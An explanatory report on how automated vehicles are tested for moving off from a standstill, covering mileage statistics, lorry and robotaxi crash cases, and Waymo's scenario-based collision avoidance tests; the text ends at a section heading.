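# Testing automated vehicles in rare critical situations: takeoff from standstill, test coverage and machine-generated maneuvers

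## Why automated vehicles are tested situation by situation

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving within stated limits. Driverless taxis in several American cities use such systems. In an ordinary car, an attentive driver catches many small mistakes, their own and the car's. Nobody in the vehicle does this when an ADS is driving, so before a company removes the human driver, it must show that the system can handle situations that could kill someone, including ones its test vehicles have rarely encountered.

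Takeoff from standstill, which regulators call "moving off", is when a stopped vehicle starts to move and picks up speed. It looks like the easiest thing an ADS does. When the light turns green, the ADS determines that the space in front of the bumper is empty, releases the brake and applies motor power. A taxi does this hundreds of times a day, and nearly every takeoff is harmless. The takeoffs that matter are those in which the ADS wrongly judges the space to be empty.

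### Terms, with a takeoff as the example

Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A city taxi's ODD might cover streets with limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in any weather except snow. The taxi would take off at traffic lights, kerbs and pedestrian crossings. An ADS for motorways would take off mainly in traffic jams, with another car ahead and rarely a pedestrian nearby. Evidence from one ODD can be of very little use in another. In the University of Warwick report *Simulation Verification & Validation*, Zhang imagines a motorway system that has driven 11 billion miles on minor roads in a desert. Zhang points out that even this would not support a claim that the system is safe on motorways.

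A scenario is a type of driving situation that unfolds over time, such as a takeoff with a pedestrian crossing in front. Engineers describe scenarios at several levels of detail. A logical scenario replaces the verbal description with parameters and gives each one a range. For example, the pedestrian walks at 3 to 5 km/h and crosses 1 to 5 metres ahead of the bumper, while the vehicle accelerates at 0.5 to 2 metres per second squared. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, so a computer or a track crew can run it as a test.

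The choice of values can determine whether a test ends in a collision. Suppose a pedestrian starts walking at the same moment as the vehicle pulls away, from 1 metre to the side of its path, and crosses 2 metres ahead of the bumper. The path is 1.9 metres wide, and the ADS has not detected the pedestrian. With a walking speed of 4 km/h and an acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the bumper reaches the pedestrian's line after 1.6 seconds. The pedestrian is then 0.8 metres into the path, and the vehicle hits them at almost 9 km/h. With a walking speed of 5 km/h and an acceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, the bumper arrives after 2.4 seconds, when the pedestrian is already about 40 centimetres clear of the path. Both tests belong to the same logical scenario, but a tester who ran only the second would record no collision and could miss the ADS's failure to detect the pedestrian.

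A maneuver is one particular execution of a driving action, recorded or generated as a time series. For a takeoff, the series might contain speed, brake pressure and motor torque, sampled 100 times a second from brake release until the vehicle reaches 20 km/h. The maneuver is what the vehicle did under the conditions set by the concrete scenario. Depending on slope, load and the timing of the brake release, a vehicle leaving the same stop line can creep or lurch. Engineers call a maneuver generated or synthetic when a model or algorithm, rather than a vehicle on the road, produces the time series.

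### What failure-free miles can prove

Deaths are rare per mile, even with humans driving, so it is hard to find out whether an ADS is safe by driving it a long way and counting the deaths.

Let λ be the number of deaths per mile, and assume that it stays constant and that deaths occur independently. (They do not quite, since one crash can kill several people.) The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). The developer wants to rule out that the ADS is as deadly as some benchmark rate λ₀. If it were, a clean record over n miles would still turn up by luck with probability e^(−λ₀n). Setting that probability to 5% and solving for n gives

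n = −ln(0.05) / λ₀ ≈ 3 / λ₀

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than a benchmark, automated vehicles must drive a number of miles equal to about three divided by the benchmark rate, without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, treats each mile as a separate trial, which gives nearly the same result when deaths are this rare. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it calculates a distance of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test vehicles, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

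The American rate has risen and fallen again since then. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or 36,640 deaths in total. The newest figure, 1.02 for January to June 2026, comes from NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The rate is usually lower in the first half of the year, so the full-year figure is the better one to use. The last column of the table assumes a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, far more than any developer's test fleet.

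| Benchmark | Events per 100 million miles | Event-free miles for 95% confidence | Time at 4 million miles a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported crashes, 2013 | 190 | 1.6 million | 3 days |
| Reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million | 1 week |
| Deaths, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million | 68 weeks |
| Deaths, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million | 73 weeks |
| Half the 2025 death rate | 0.55 | 545 million | 136 weeks |

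Driving 272 million miles without a death would show only that the ADS is probably no worse than the average for all American driving, including drunk drivers and motorcyclists. Showing that it is at least twice as safe would take twice the distance. The average is also a crude benchmark because death rates vary by state. In 2025, Arizona had 1.50 deaths per 100 million miles and Massachusetts had 0.57, so the same calculation gives 200 million miles for Arizona and more than 500 million for Massachusetts.

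These figures assume that nobody dies during the test. With one death, the requirement at the 2025 rate rises from 272 million to about 431 million miles, and with two, to about 572 million. Measuring the death rate takes even more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% would need 96 observed deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same 100 vehicles.

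### What 271 million driverless miles have shown

One fleet has now driven distances of this order. In August 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. According to Waymo's safety data, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost the 272 million in the table.

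The match is a coincidence and does not settle the question. The calculation holds only for a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately but includes them in the category "serious injury or worse". Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistical test on deaths alone. It also advises against using the national average as a benchmark, since crash rates differ so much from place to place.

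Automated vehicles have driven enough miles to measure more common harms. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. It also reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about 93. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download and check the data. Reporting differences alone probably don't explain a gap that large.

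These miles cannot justify the release that produced them, because Waymo collected them by running a taxi service after it had already decided, on other evidence, that the vehicles could operate without drivers. The company describes the crash data as a check after the fact. Before a release, it relies on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe to release.

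Software changes make the problem worse. The formula assumes one constant rate λ, and a new version of the driving software may have a different one. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. If a company with that fleet replaced its software every four weeks (an invented schedule), each version would collect about 16 million miles. Driving that far without a death rules out only death rates above roughly 19 per 100 million miles, seventeen times the national figure. This is too pessimistic, because successive versions share most of their behavior and some of the old evidence surely carries over. But the mileage doesn't show how much carries over, and a change to the way the vehicle moves off could invalidate the evidence about pedestrians at the bumper. Waymo pools all its releases when it compares itself with human drivers, as researchers have long done for features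 like automatic emergency braking. That is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect so far, but to judge whether the next version is safe, Waymo evaluates each candidate separately.

### Staging the rare case

Testing by scenario lets a developer stage rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. In an invented example, a pedestrian steps in front of a departing vehicle once in 100,000 takeoffs, and the ADS fails to stop in one of every 100 such cases, which results in one collision per 10 million takeoffs. To rule out a collision rate that high by ordinary driving, the developer would need about 30 million takeoffs without a collision. If the developer stages the pedestrian every time, about 300 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 100.

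Staging these encounters greatly reduces the testing needed, but it depends on two assumptions. The developer has to know how often pedestrians really step out, and the 300 staged pedestrians have to resemble real ones in speed, distance, timing and everything else that affects the ADS. Driving on public roads meets both conditions automatically, whereas in scenario testing the developer has to show that they hold. Most of the disagreement about scenario testing is over how well developers do this.

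Developers run such tests in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. A UN regulation of June 2026 requires manufacturers to use all three (UN News, 2026).

In simulation, the ADS software drives through a modelled street. Engineers can repeat one takeoff thousands of times, shifting the pedestrian by ten centimetres each time, without endangering anyone. A narrower form, software-in-the-loop testing, runs vehicle software on a computer and feeds it simulated input signals, for instance the wheel speeds and brake pressures of a takeoff. The simplest traffic simulation replays a recorded drive. Waymo considers this insufficient because the recorded road users do not react to the vehicle, and it prefers closed-loop simulation, in which they do. This probably matters a lot for takeoffs, since a pedestrian who sees a car creep forward may stop, hurry or step back. Waymo has simulated tens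 of billions of miles.

But a simulator can be wrong. Wagner, Groh and colleagues, in *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, a 2019 paper from the Technical University of Munich and BMW, argue that nobody can validate an entire simulation, and that engineers can only compare a real drive with its simulated copy and then trust small variations around it. In their test, a prototype drove itself at 100 km/h while another car cut in and braked. The prototype's sensors placed that car about 1.4 metres farther away than it was. A simulation built from the true positions therefore gives the ADS more accurate information than it had on the road, and the ADS may behave differently. An error of 1.4 metres is modest on a motorway, but at a standstill it would take up most of the 2-metre gap in the example above.

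Track tests use a real vehicle, with its own sensors, tyres and brakes, and a soft dummy in place of the pedestrian. The crew controls the gap and the timing, and can find out things that have to be assumed in a simulation, such as how quickly the brake takes effect again just after it has released. But physical tests are slow and expensive, and some need the right weather. Zhang proposes using simulation first to narrow a large number of scenarios down to a few interesting ones, then running those with the real vehicle.

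Public roads are the only place where automated vehicles can be tested in situations nobody thought of. Kalra and Paddock show by calculation that test driving cannot prove safety, but they still call extensive road testing essential because the conditions are so varied and unpredictable. During development, a trained operator usually sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. Wagner and colleagues note that a specific scenario cannot be reconstructed exactly on the road. To learn more from a near miss at a crossing, engineers therefore have to take the recording back to the simulator or the track.

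To build an ADS that moves off safely, a developer has to find out how takeoffs go wrong, choose the scenarios worth testing and turn them into parameters with sensible ranges. It then has to measure how much of the resulting parameter space its tests have covered, and estimate what its recordings have missed. It can generate the missing maneuvers, both the vehicle's own signals and the movements of the people around it, but it has to check that these could happen on a real street before counting them as tests. Finally, someone has to review all of this and decide whether the vehicle may operate without a driver.

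## What goes wrong when a stopped vehicle moves off

Some of the best evidence on how takeoffs go wrong concerns lorries in London. In *HGV Safety Permit for London*, Knight, Dodd and colleagues (2018) analysed police records from 2008 to 2017 for Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Over that period, lorries over 7.5 tonnes killed 132 pedestrians and cyclists in the city, 42 of them while moving off.

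| What the lorry was doing | Pedestrians killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving off | 37 | 5 | 42 |
| Going straight ahead in traffic | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Turning left | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| Turning right | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Anything else | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| All | 90 | 42 | 132 |

Lorries pulling away killed more pedestrians than lorries driving at ordinary speeds. Most of the cyclists died beside lorries turning left, but many of those turns also began from a standstill. In one sample of fatal left-turn collisions that Knight and colleagues cite, about 70% of the lorries were stationary before the turn, usually at a traffic light with the cyclist riding up beside them. The police record these cases as turns, so the figure of 42 probably understates the number of deaths that began with a takeoff.

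### How a lorry runs someone over at walking pace

In the typical case, a pedestrian crosses in front of a lorry waiting at a red light, too close for the driver to see. The light turns green before the pedestrian has passed the lorry's far corner, and the driver pulls away. In the fatal cases, the lorry usually knocks the person down and then drives over them. The size of the zone that the driver cannot see through the windscreen depends on the cab. Some lorries have no such zone, while in others an average driver cannot see a man 1.75 metres tall standing 1.5 metres ahead of the bumper. The zone extends further for shorter people.

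Where a lorry moving off fatally hit a pedestrian with its front, the police listed the lorry's blind spot as a possible cause in 73% of deaths and the driver's failure to look properly in 50%. Darkness seems to matter little, since 87% of all the pedestrians killed by lorries in London over the decade, in any manoeuvre, died in daylight.

The police records contain no speeds, so Knight and colleagues took them from a national database of in-depth lorry crash investigations. In its 34 cases of a lorry moving off and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the average impact speed was 6.3 mph (10 km/h) and the average speed before the collision was 5.9 mph. Braking would have made the impact speed lower than the speed before the collision, so hardly any of these drivers can have braked. Most of them saw the person too late or not at all.

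The speeds also suggest where the victims were when the lorry started. A lorry accelerating at 1 metre per second squared needs about 4 metres and nearly 3 seconds to reach 6.3 mph, and a pedestrian walks about 3 metres in that time. On average, then, the victim was probably not standing against the bumper. Some were a few metres ahead, where the driver could have seen them, and others had not yet stepped into the lorry's path. A driver or ADS that checks the space in front only when releasing the brake will miss the second group.

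London's figures have improved since then. In 2019 the city introduced a standard that rates lorries by how much the driver can see directly and requires those with a poor rating to carry extra safety equipment. According to Transport for London's *Pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist deaths, and serious injuries in collisions with HGVs* (2025), lorries over 12 tonnes killed or seriously injured an average of 71 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists a year in 2017–2019, and 35 in 2024. Deaths fell from 17 a year to 11. Transport for London credits the standard, which seems plausible, since the total for 2022–2024 fell by more than a third while casualties across the whole road network fell by only 4.5%. But it does not divide these numbers by manoeuvre, so they don't show how many people still die in front of lorries that are moving off.

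Moving off accounts for a much smaller share of injuries than of deaths. In *Vulnerable Road User Protection from Heavy Goods Vehicles*, Frampton and Millington (2022) counted 372 collisions in Great Britain in 2019 in which a lorry injured a pedestrian or cyclist. The lorry was moving off in only 26 of them (7%). An earlier study they cite, based on data from 2010 to 2015, gives 32%. The true share can hardly have fallen that far in a few years, so cases were probably selected differently in the two studies. If the lower number is about right, lorry takeoffs cause few collisions, but these are unusually likely to be fatal. London is not the whole country, and its crowded pavements may account for some of the difference.

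A car driver sits lower than a lorry driver, behind a shorter bonnet, and sees the road much closer to the bumper. A car also weighs a small fraction of what a lorry does, and a person it hits at 10 km/h is probably less likely to end up under the wheels. A robotaxi developer therefore cannot apply the 32% share of deaths for lorries to cars. The developer can still use the sequence of events, because a taxi waits at the same red lights as a lorry, with the same people crossing in front of it.

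### Cruise's two crashes in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On 26 August, one of them was waiting at a traffic light and set off when the light turned green. A pedestrian then stepped off the kerb into the crosswalk. The car swerved and braked but hit the person at 1.4 mph (about 2 km/h). *Federal regulators are investigating whether Cruise robotaxis are risky to pedestrians* (Laing and Welch, 2023) reports that the pedestrian went to hospital complaining of knee pain.

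This is close to the London sequence, except that the ADS detected the person and reacted. In his blog Safe Autonomy (2023), the safety engineer Philip Koopman asks why the car swerved first and then braked, instead of doing both at once. He also asks whether it should have accelerated more gently, since the light had only just changed and people often make a last dash across at that point.

A rough calculation shows how much the second question matters. One second into a takeoff at 2 metres per second squared, a car is moving at 2 metres per second. If its brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow it at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 0.9 metres to stop. At half the acceleration, it needs about 0.4 metres. That half-metre difference could easily decide whether the car narrowly misses someone or causes a minor injury.

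The crash of 2 October 2023 was far worse, and it involved two takeoffs. Koopman (2024) reconstructed it in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from reports that Cruise commissioned. An empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light and set off when it turned green. A woman then started across the far side of the intersection against her signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane, and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

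| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | The light changes | 0 |
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the far crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses continuous track of her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
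| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop on top of her | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, 20 feet further on | 0 |

In the first takeoff, the car's speed more than doubled during the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent in its lane. The software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, but Koopman objects to relying on that prediction. California law requires a driver who approaches a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and a pedestrian who has left the lane can come back. If the woman had noticed the Nissan, she might have run back to the kerb she came from, across the path of the accelerating car.

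The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with the California regulator, fairly blames the crash on the Nissan's driver, who fled. But an ADS encounters bad drivers every day, and the software had the information it needed. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, it predicted paths for the two of them that were consistent with a collision. It was not programmed to look for collisions between other road users, so the car drove on past her.

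According to the engineering analysis that Koopman draws on, the Cruise car could also have avoided the impact altogether by braking at the moment the woman entered the lane. Stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet takes a deceleration of about 5 metres per second squared, or about 7.5 if the brakes need a quarter of a second to act, and a car with good tyres can do that on a dry road. The car sent its braking command half a second later, which was too late to avoid the impact.

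The second takeoff ended Cruise's driverless service. After a collision, the Cruise software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic, depending on where the car had been hit, how hard, and by whom. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software classified this collision as a side impact and therefore pulled over. The car set off a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the woman underneath it. It was already moving when Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected.

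Several errors led to this. The software had lost track of the woman before the impact. Just before and after the impact, the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, the laser scanner that measures distances. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car's estimate of its own position was wrong. One of its wheels then spun against the woman's body, and the software registered the fault and stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent, the consultancy that did the technical analysis for Cruise, accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

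For an NHTSA investigation into how its cars behaved around pedestrians, Cruise searched its records and found 1,113 reports of a conflict with a pedestrian. Five were collisions and three caused injuries, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case because Cruise had recalled the software and then gone out of business.

### Cases at Toyota and Waymo

An automated vehicle can also hit someone during a takeoff when a person is at the controls. In August 2021 an e-Palette, a small electric bus that Toyota had supplied to the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics, hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a judo competitor with impaired vision, who had to miss his event. Akio Toyoda, then Toyota's president, said that the bus had stopped at a junction and that the operator on board was steering it round the corner by joystick at 1 or 2 km/h. Toyota later said that the sensors had detected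 Kitazono and triggered the brake, and that the operator had also braked, but the bus touched him before it stopped. The collision is weak evidence about automated driving decisions because a human decided to move off, but it shows that a vehicle can detect someone very close, brake at walking pace and still hit them.

None of the 2026 Waymo cases that clearly involve a takeoff resembles Cruise's. In the most similar one, the vehicle that moved off had a human driver. One evening in July, a Waymo taxi in Miami Beach was yielding to a pedestrian when a parked car pulled out from the opposite kerb. The taxi stopped, and the other car began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the stationary taxi. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved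 in a crash*.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a November 2023 crash in San Francisco involving a Waymo that had been waiting at a red light beside another car. After the light turned green, both entered the intersection, and a driver fleeing the police ran the red light, hit both cars and then struck two pedestrians on the pavement. The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* mentions no injuries in the Waymo. Danger can therefore also come from the side when a vehicle moves off, and a vehicle that watches only the space ahead will miss it.

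### Which human causes carry over to an ADS

An ADS does not have a driver's blind spot. Loughborough University's *Reducing HGV blind spots* reports that a lorry driver has to use six mirrors and three windows to keep track of the people nearby, and can only look at one at a time. An ADS monitors all its cameras, lidars and radars at once, continuously. Two of the causes police recorded in London, the blind spot and the failure to look, should therefore mostly disappear. It is hard to say how many deaths that would prevent. Investigators reviewed 50 cases in the national database of pedestrians killed by lorries moving off and thought a better forward view might have helped in 46. Knight and colleagues weighted each case by the confidence in that judgement and estimated that the better view would have prevented 23 of the deaths. That estimate is probably too low for an ADS, because it assumes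 a human driver who still has to look in the right place and react in time.

But sensors have blind zones too, and these are largest right next to the vehicle, where its body blocks the view. The lidar on the Cruise car, for example, could not detect the woman underneath the car. Frampton and Millington moved a target about 1.27 metres tall around a 32-tonne tipper lorry already fitted with ultrasonic sensors that met London's rules. The foremost sensor missed 70% of the positions around the front corner that the researchers thought it should cover. It was a cheap add-on mounted on the side of the lorry, and the rules did not require it to cover the front, so the result does not apply directly to a robotaxi with dozens of sensors. Summerskill, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *The Development of the Transport for London Progressive Safer System*, give reasons why such sensors perform badly.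 They found that simple ultrasonic sensors cannot tell people from street furniture, and that suppliers often limit their range to a metre to avoid constant false alarms. An ADS has better equipment but faces the same trade-off. If it stops for everything near the bumper, it will often be unable to move off, but the more it is tuned to ignore litter and bollards, the more likely it may be to ignore a person.

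Human drivers also lose track of people, though they usually recover from it better than an ADS does. An ADS links detections from one moment to the next into a track for each object. When the detections stop, because something hides the person or the software no longer recognises them, the system needs a rule for how long to keep the track. Dropping it too early means ignoring someone who may still be there, while keeping it too long makes the car brake for people who have left. Suppose a pedestrian walks up to a waiting taxi, bends down beside the bumper to pick up their keys and drops below the sensors' view. If the software deletes the track after two seconds and the light turns green after four, the ADS treats the space in front of the car as empty while the pedestrian is still there. A human driver who watched the pedestrian bend down would wait for them to reappear. UN Regulation 159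 sets tests for systems that warn lorry drivers of people in front when moving off. It covers detecting those people, but an ADS also needs a memory of having detected them.

The decision about when to go probably carries over best. On 2 October, the Nissan's driver and the Cruise software set off at the same light, and neither slowed for the woman in the crosswalk ahead. The driver presumably assumed that she would keep walking, and the Cruise software made the same assumption explicitly. But pedestrians can fall, as a two-year-old girl did in August 2026 while crossing a San Francisco street with her father. A Waymo taxi stopped within 13 feet of her. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the father told reporters the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo said it would not have hit her. In either case, a fallen child stays in the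 road much longer than a prediction based on walking speed allows, and she is much harder to see.

Koopman's remedy is to wait, or to creep forward, until the pedestrian is out of the road. Waiting can lead to rear-end collisions. That same month, a driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo taxi that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports that the police cited the human driver for following too closely. A developer who makes its vehicles more hesitant at green lights will get more collisions of this kind, most of which will only dent bumpers. That seems worthwhile if fewer people are run over, but the developer should count both kinds of collision.

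### Why recordings contain so few bad takeoffs

A taxi moves off hundreds of times a day, so a fleet of a thousand records millions of takeoffs within a couple of weeks. Almost all of them are useless for finding out how takeoffs fail, because nobody was in front of the car. A collision requires someone to be within a few metres, and the sensors or tracking must miss them, or the prediction must be wrong about them, in the second or two when the vehicle starts. Cruise estimated that its cars would have a collision like the one in October, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 to 100 million miles. At the time, its cars had driven a little over 5 million. On those figures, the chance of having met at least one such case was between 5% and 40%, and ruling out a risk of that size by driving alone would have taken 30 to 300 million miles without an occurrence. Cruise took about three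 weeks to check its records and simulations for similar cases, partly, it said, because they are rare.

Successful fleets provide even less evidence. Even if all 7 of Waymo's pedestrian-injury crashes had happened during a takeoff, they would be too few to show which walking speeds and distances are dangerous. Near misses provide much more data. Cruise's conflict reports outnumbered its pedestrian collisions by more than 200 to one. But companies hold most of the data on near misses, and the public crash reports to NHTSA are short narratives with the dates and street names blacked out.

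During testing, safety drivers reduce the data further, and the better they are, the fewer real failures the developer sees. A trained operator who notices someone hurrying towards the bumper brakes before it is clear whether the ADS would have. Because the recorded takeoff was cut short, engineers have to simulate the rest, including how the pedestrian would have moved if the car had kept going.

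The worst gap in the recordings is near misses with people the sensors did not detect. If the sensors miss a person crouching at the bumper and that person happens to step back in time, the log shows an ordinary takeoff into an empty space, and a search for pedestrians near the vehicle will not return it. A developer can find such cases only with information from outside the ADS, such as an extra camera low on the bumper, a passer-by's complaint or a test in which the engineers know where they put the dummy.

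## Choosing the situations that must be tested

Recordings contain so few bad takeoffs that developers also have to gather test situations from other sources. Most combine crash records, driving logs, hazard analysis, their engineers' judgement and legal requirements.

### What each source leaves out

Crash records show which situations kill people, as the London police data did for lorries moving off, but they lack detail. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) points out that police reports and later investigations contain little information about how everyone was moving before the crash, and that some kinds of collision are underreported. Crash records also describe the mistakes of human drivers, so they would not have led anyone to test a situation like Cruise's second takeoff, when a woman was under the car.

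Driving logs show how ordinary people walk, ride and drive, but they contain few conflicts, so Waymo searches its logs for conditions that could lead to one. Before it started driverless service in San Francisco, it counted 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians there and in central Phoenix as in Chandler, the suburb where it already operated. In San Francisco, its vehicles were also 50 times as likely to come across more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds. Its engineers then staged cases in which one person breaks out of a crowd into the vehicle's path.

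Hazard analysis starts from the vehicle. The international standard ISO 21448 covers harm that a system causes even though nothing in it is broken. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, describes how such harm comes about. Some function has a weakness, such as a camera-based detector that works poorly in glare. A triggering condition, such as a low sun, makes the detector miss a pedestrian. The miss becomes a hazard if neither the tracking software nor another sensor makes up for it, and the hazard leads to harm if someone is in the way. For a takeoff, this analysis gives a test with a low sun behind the crossing, a pedestrian 2 metres from the bumper and a light that has just turned green.

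An analyst can find failures this way that have never happened on a road, but only by thinking of what would trigger them. Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines an ODD completely, so nobody can work through all of it. Engineers fill some of the gaps from experience. For instance, Waymo's engineers staged a pedestrian jumping off the back of a double-parked delivery truck. Engineers probably remember striking cases like this better than dull ones.

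Traffic law covers behavior, such as driving past a stopped school bus, that rarely appears in crash data because it seldom leads to a crash. But legislators write laws for human drivers and don't usually forbid things that no human would do.

### How Waymo builds its list

Waymo's collision avoidance tests combine all of these sources. They cover cases where the ADS is in what Waymo calls the responder role, meaning that another road user does something surprising and the ADS has to brake or swerve. Waymo uses other methods to examine failures such as a broken sensor.

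Waymo's engineers systematically combine items from a list of road users, starting and ending positions, signs and signals, road features and maneuvers. They drop the combinations that the operational design domain excludes or that cannot lead to a conflict, and add factors that make a case harder, such as a blocked view, a steep slope or a low sun. Then they compare the result with national crash databases and with video from instrumented cars, from which they also take realistic speeds and accelerations. If Waymo's test vehicles later meet a situation on the road that is missing from the scenario database, the engineers add it.

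Waymo tests representative cases because testing every combination of values would take too long, and it wants an answer within several weeks of choosing a software version. When a car pulls out of a driveway, for example, it hardly matters whether the road has three lanes or five, but a parked van that blocks the view does matter. Waymo also avoids filling the set with cases that are too easy or impossible. To check this, it runs its model of a human driver with several response times. If the failure rates in a group of scenarios do not differ significantly between response times, that group does not help distinguish a good driver from a worse one, and the engineers add scenarios to it.

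### The reference driver and the pass mark

This model is Waymo's reference driver, a simulated careful human whose results the ADS has to match. Waymo calls it NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Its response time is a straight-line function of how long the surprising event takes to unfold:

response time = a + b × unfolding time

A smaller a makes the modeled driver react faster, and Waymo uses a smaller a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. Waymo then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, although a real driver would have to choose one without knowing the result. No human is this attentive all the time, so the standard is well above average driving.

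But the reference driver only takes over when the conflict starts, with the speed and position that the ADS chose. If the ADS approaches a crossing too fast, so does its reference driver, and if the ADS moves off when a careful person would have waited, the reference driver has moved off too. The comparison can therefore show that the ADS brakes well once somebody steps out, but not that it should have stayed where it was, which was Koopman's main objection to both Cruise takeoffs.

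To pass, the ADS must have no more collisions than the reference driver, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. "Likely" means an estimated probability of at least 5% between vehicles, 10% for an adult pedestrian or a cyclist, and 1.5% for a child on foot. Waymo groups its scenarios by type of conflict and other party. The ADS has to pass in every group, as well as for all vehicles together and all vulnerable road users together, so good results with cars cannot make up for bad ones with pedestrians. Within a group, the ADS may still do worse than the reference driver in individual scenarios.

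For the start of driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. It ran all of them in simulation, mostly with sensor data from a test track, and repeated about 70 on the track itself with soft dummies. The ADS passed, but Kusano and colleagues do not give the number of collisions in each group, so outsiders cannot tell by what margin. In one group, with pedestrians crossing in front, the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version. It was braking earlier and harder where the old version had passed close by. Waymo considered this more cautious and, since the group still met the criterion, made the defensible judgement to change nothing.

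Waymo also checked the list against its own road tests by simulating what would have happened if safety drivers had not intervened. In 419 of the simulated collisions, the ADS was responding to someone else's surprising move. The database had no matching scenario for 106 of them (25%). Of those 106, 46 were takeoffs by other vehicles, which left parking spaces or driveways in ways that nobody had anticipated. Kusano and colleagues took the result as a sign that the database covered most situations, and they added the missing ones. Still, a list that experienced people had drawn up from several sources lacked a quarter of the dangerous situations found in the road tests.

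The scenarios carry no weights for how often they occur, so a pass does not translate into a crash rate.

### What Waymo has published since

Waymo (2022) said it had continued to use these tests to evaluate new software. The engineering society SAE published the method paper in April 2026 (Kusano et al., 2026). This version still reports on San Francisco and Phoenix, although the fleet now also drives in other cities.

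A second paper from the same month, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compares the Waymo software with the reference driver, NIEON. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years in Chandler and simulated each system in the place of the driver who had to respond. In 16 conflicts, the Waymo software prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be luck. The stronger evidence is that the risk was lower with the Waymo software in every simulated case, though Waymo built both the software and NIEON.

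In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a successor to NIEON developed with the Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts. ReD also models how drivers revise their beliefs about what others will do and how they choose between braking and swerving. Waymo says ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a conflict and avoids it altogether, which NIEON cannot do. The public evidence for models of this kind is still limited. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compared one such model with people in a driving simulator at an intersection, using 26 human responses for each type of conflict.

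Collision avoidance is one part of Waymo's case for release. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sorts Waymo's acceptance criteria by how severe an outcome could be and by the role of the ADS in the conflict. Waymo (2025) lists twelve criteria in all and notes that the industry has not agreed on how a company should decide that it is ready.

### What the rules ask for

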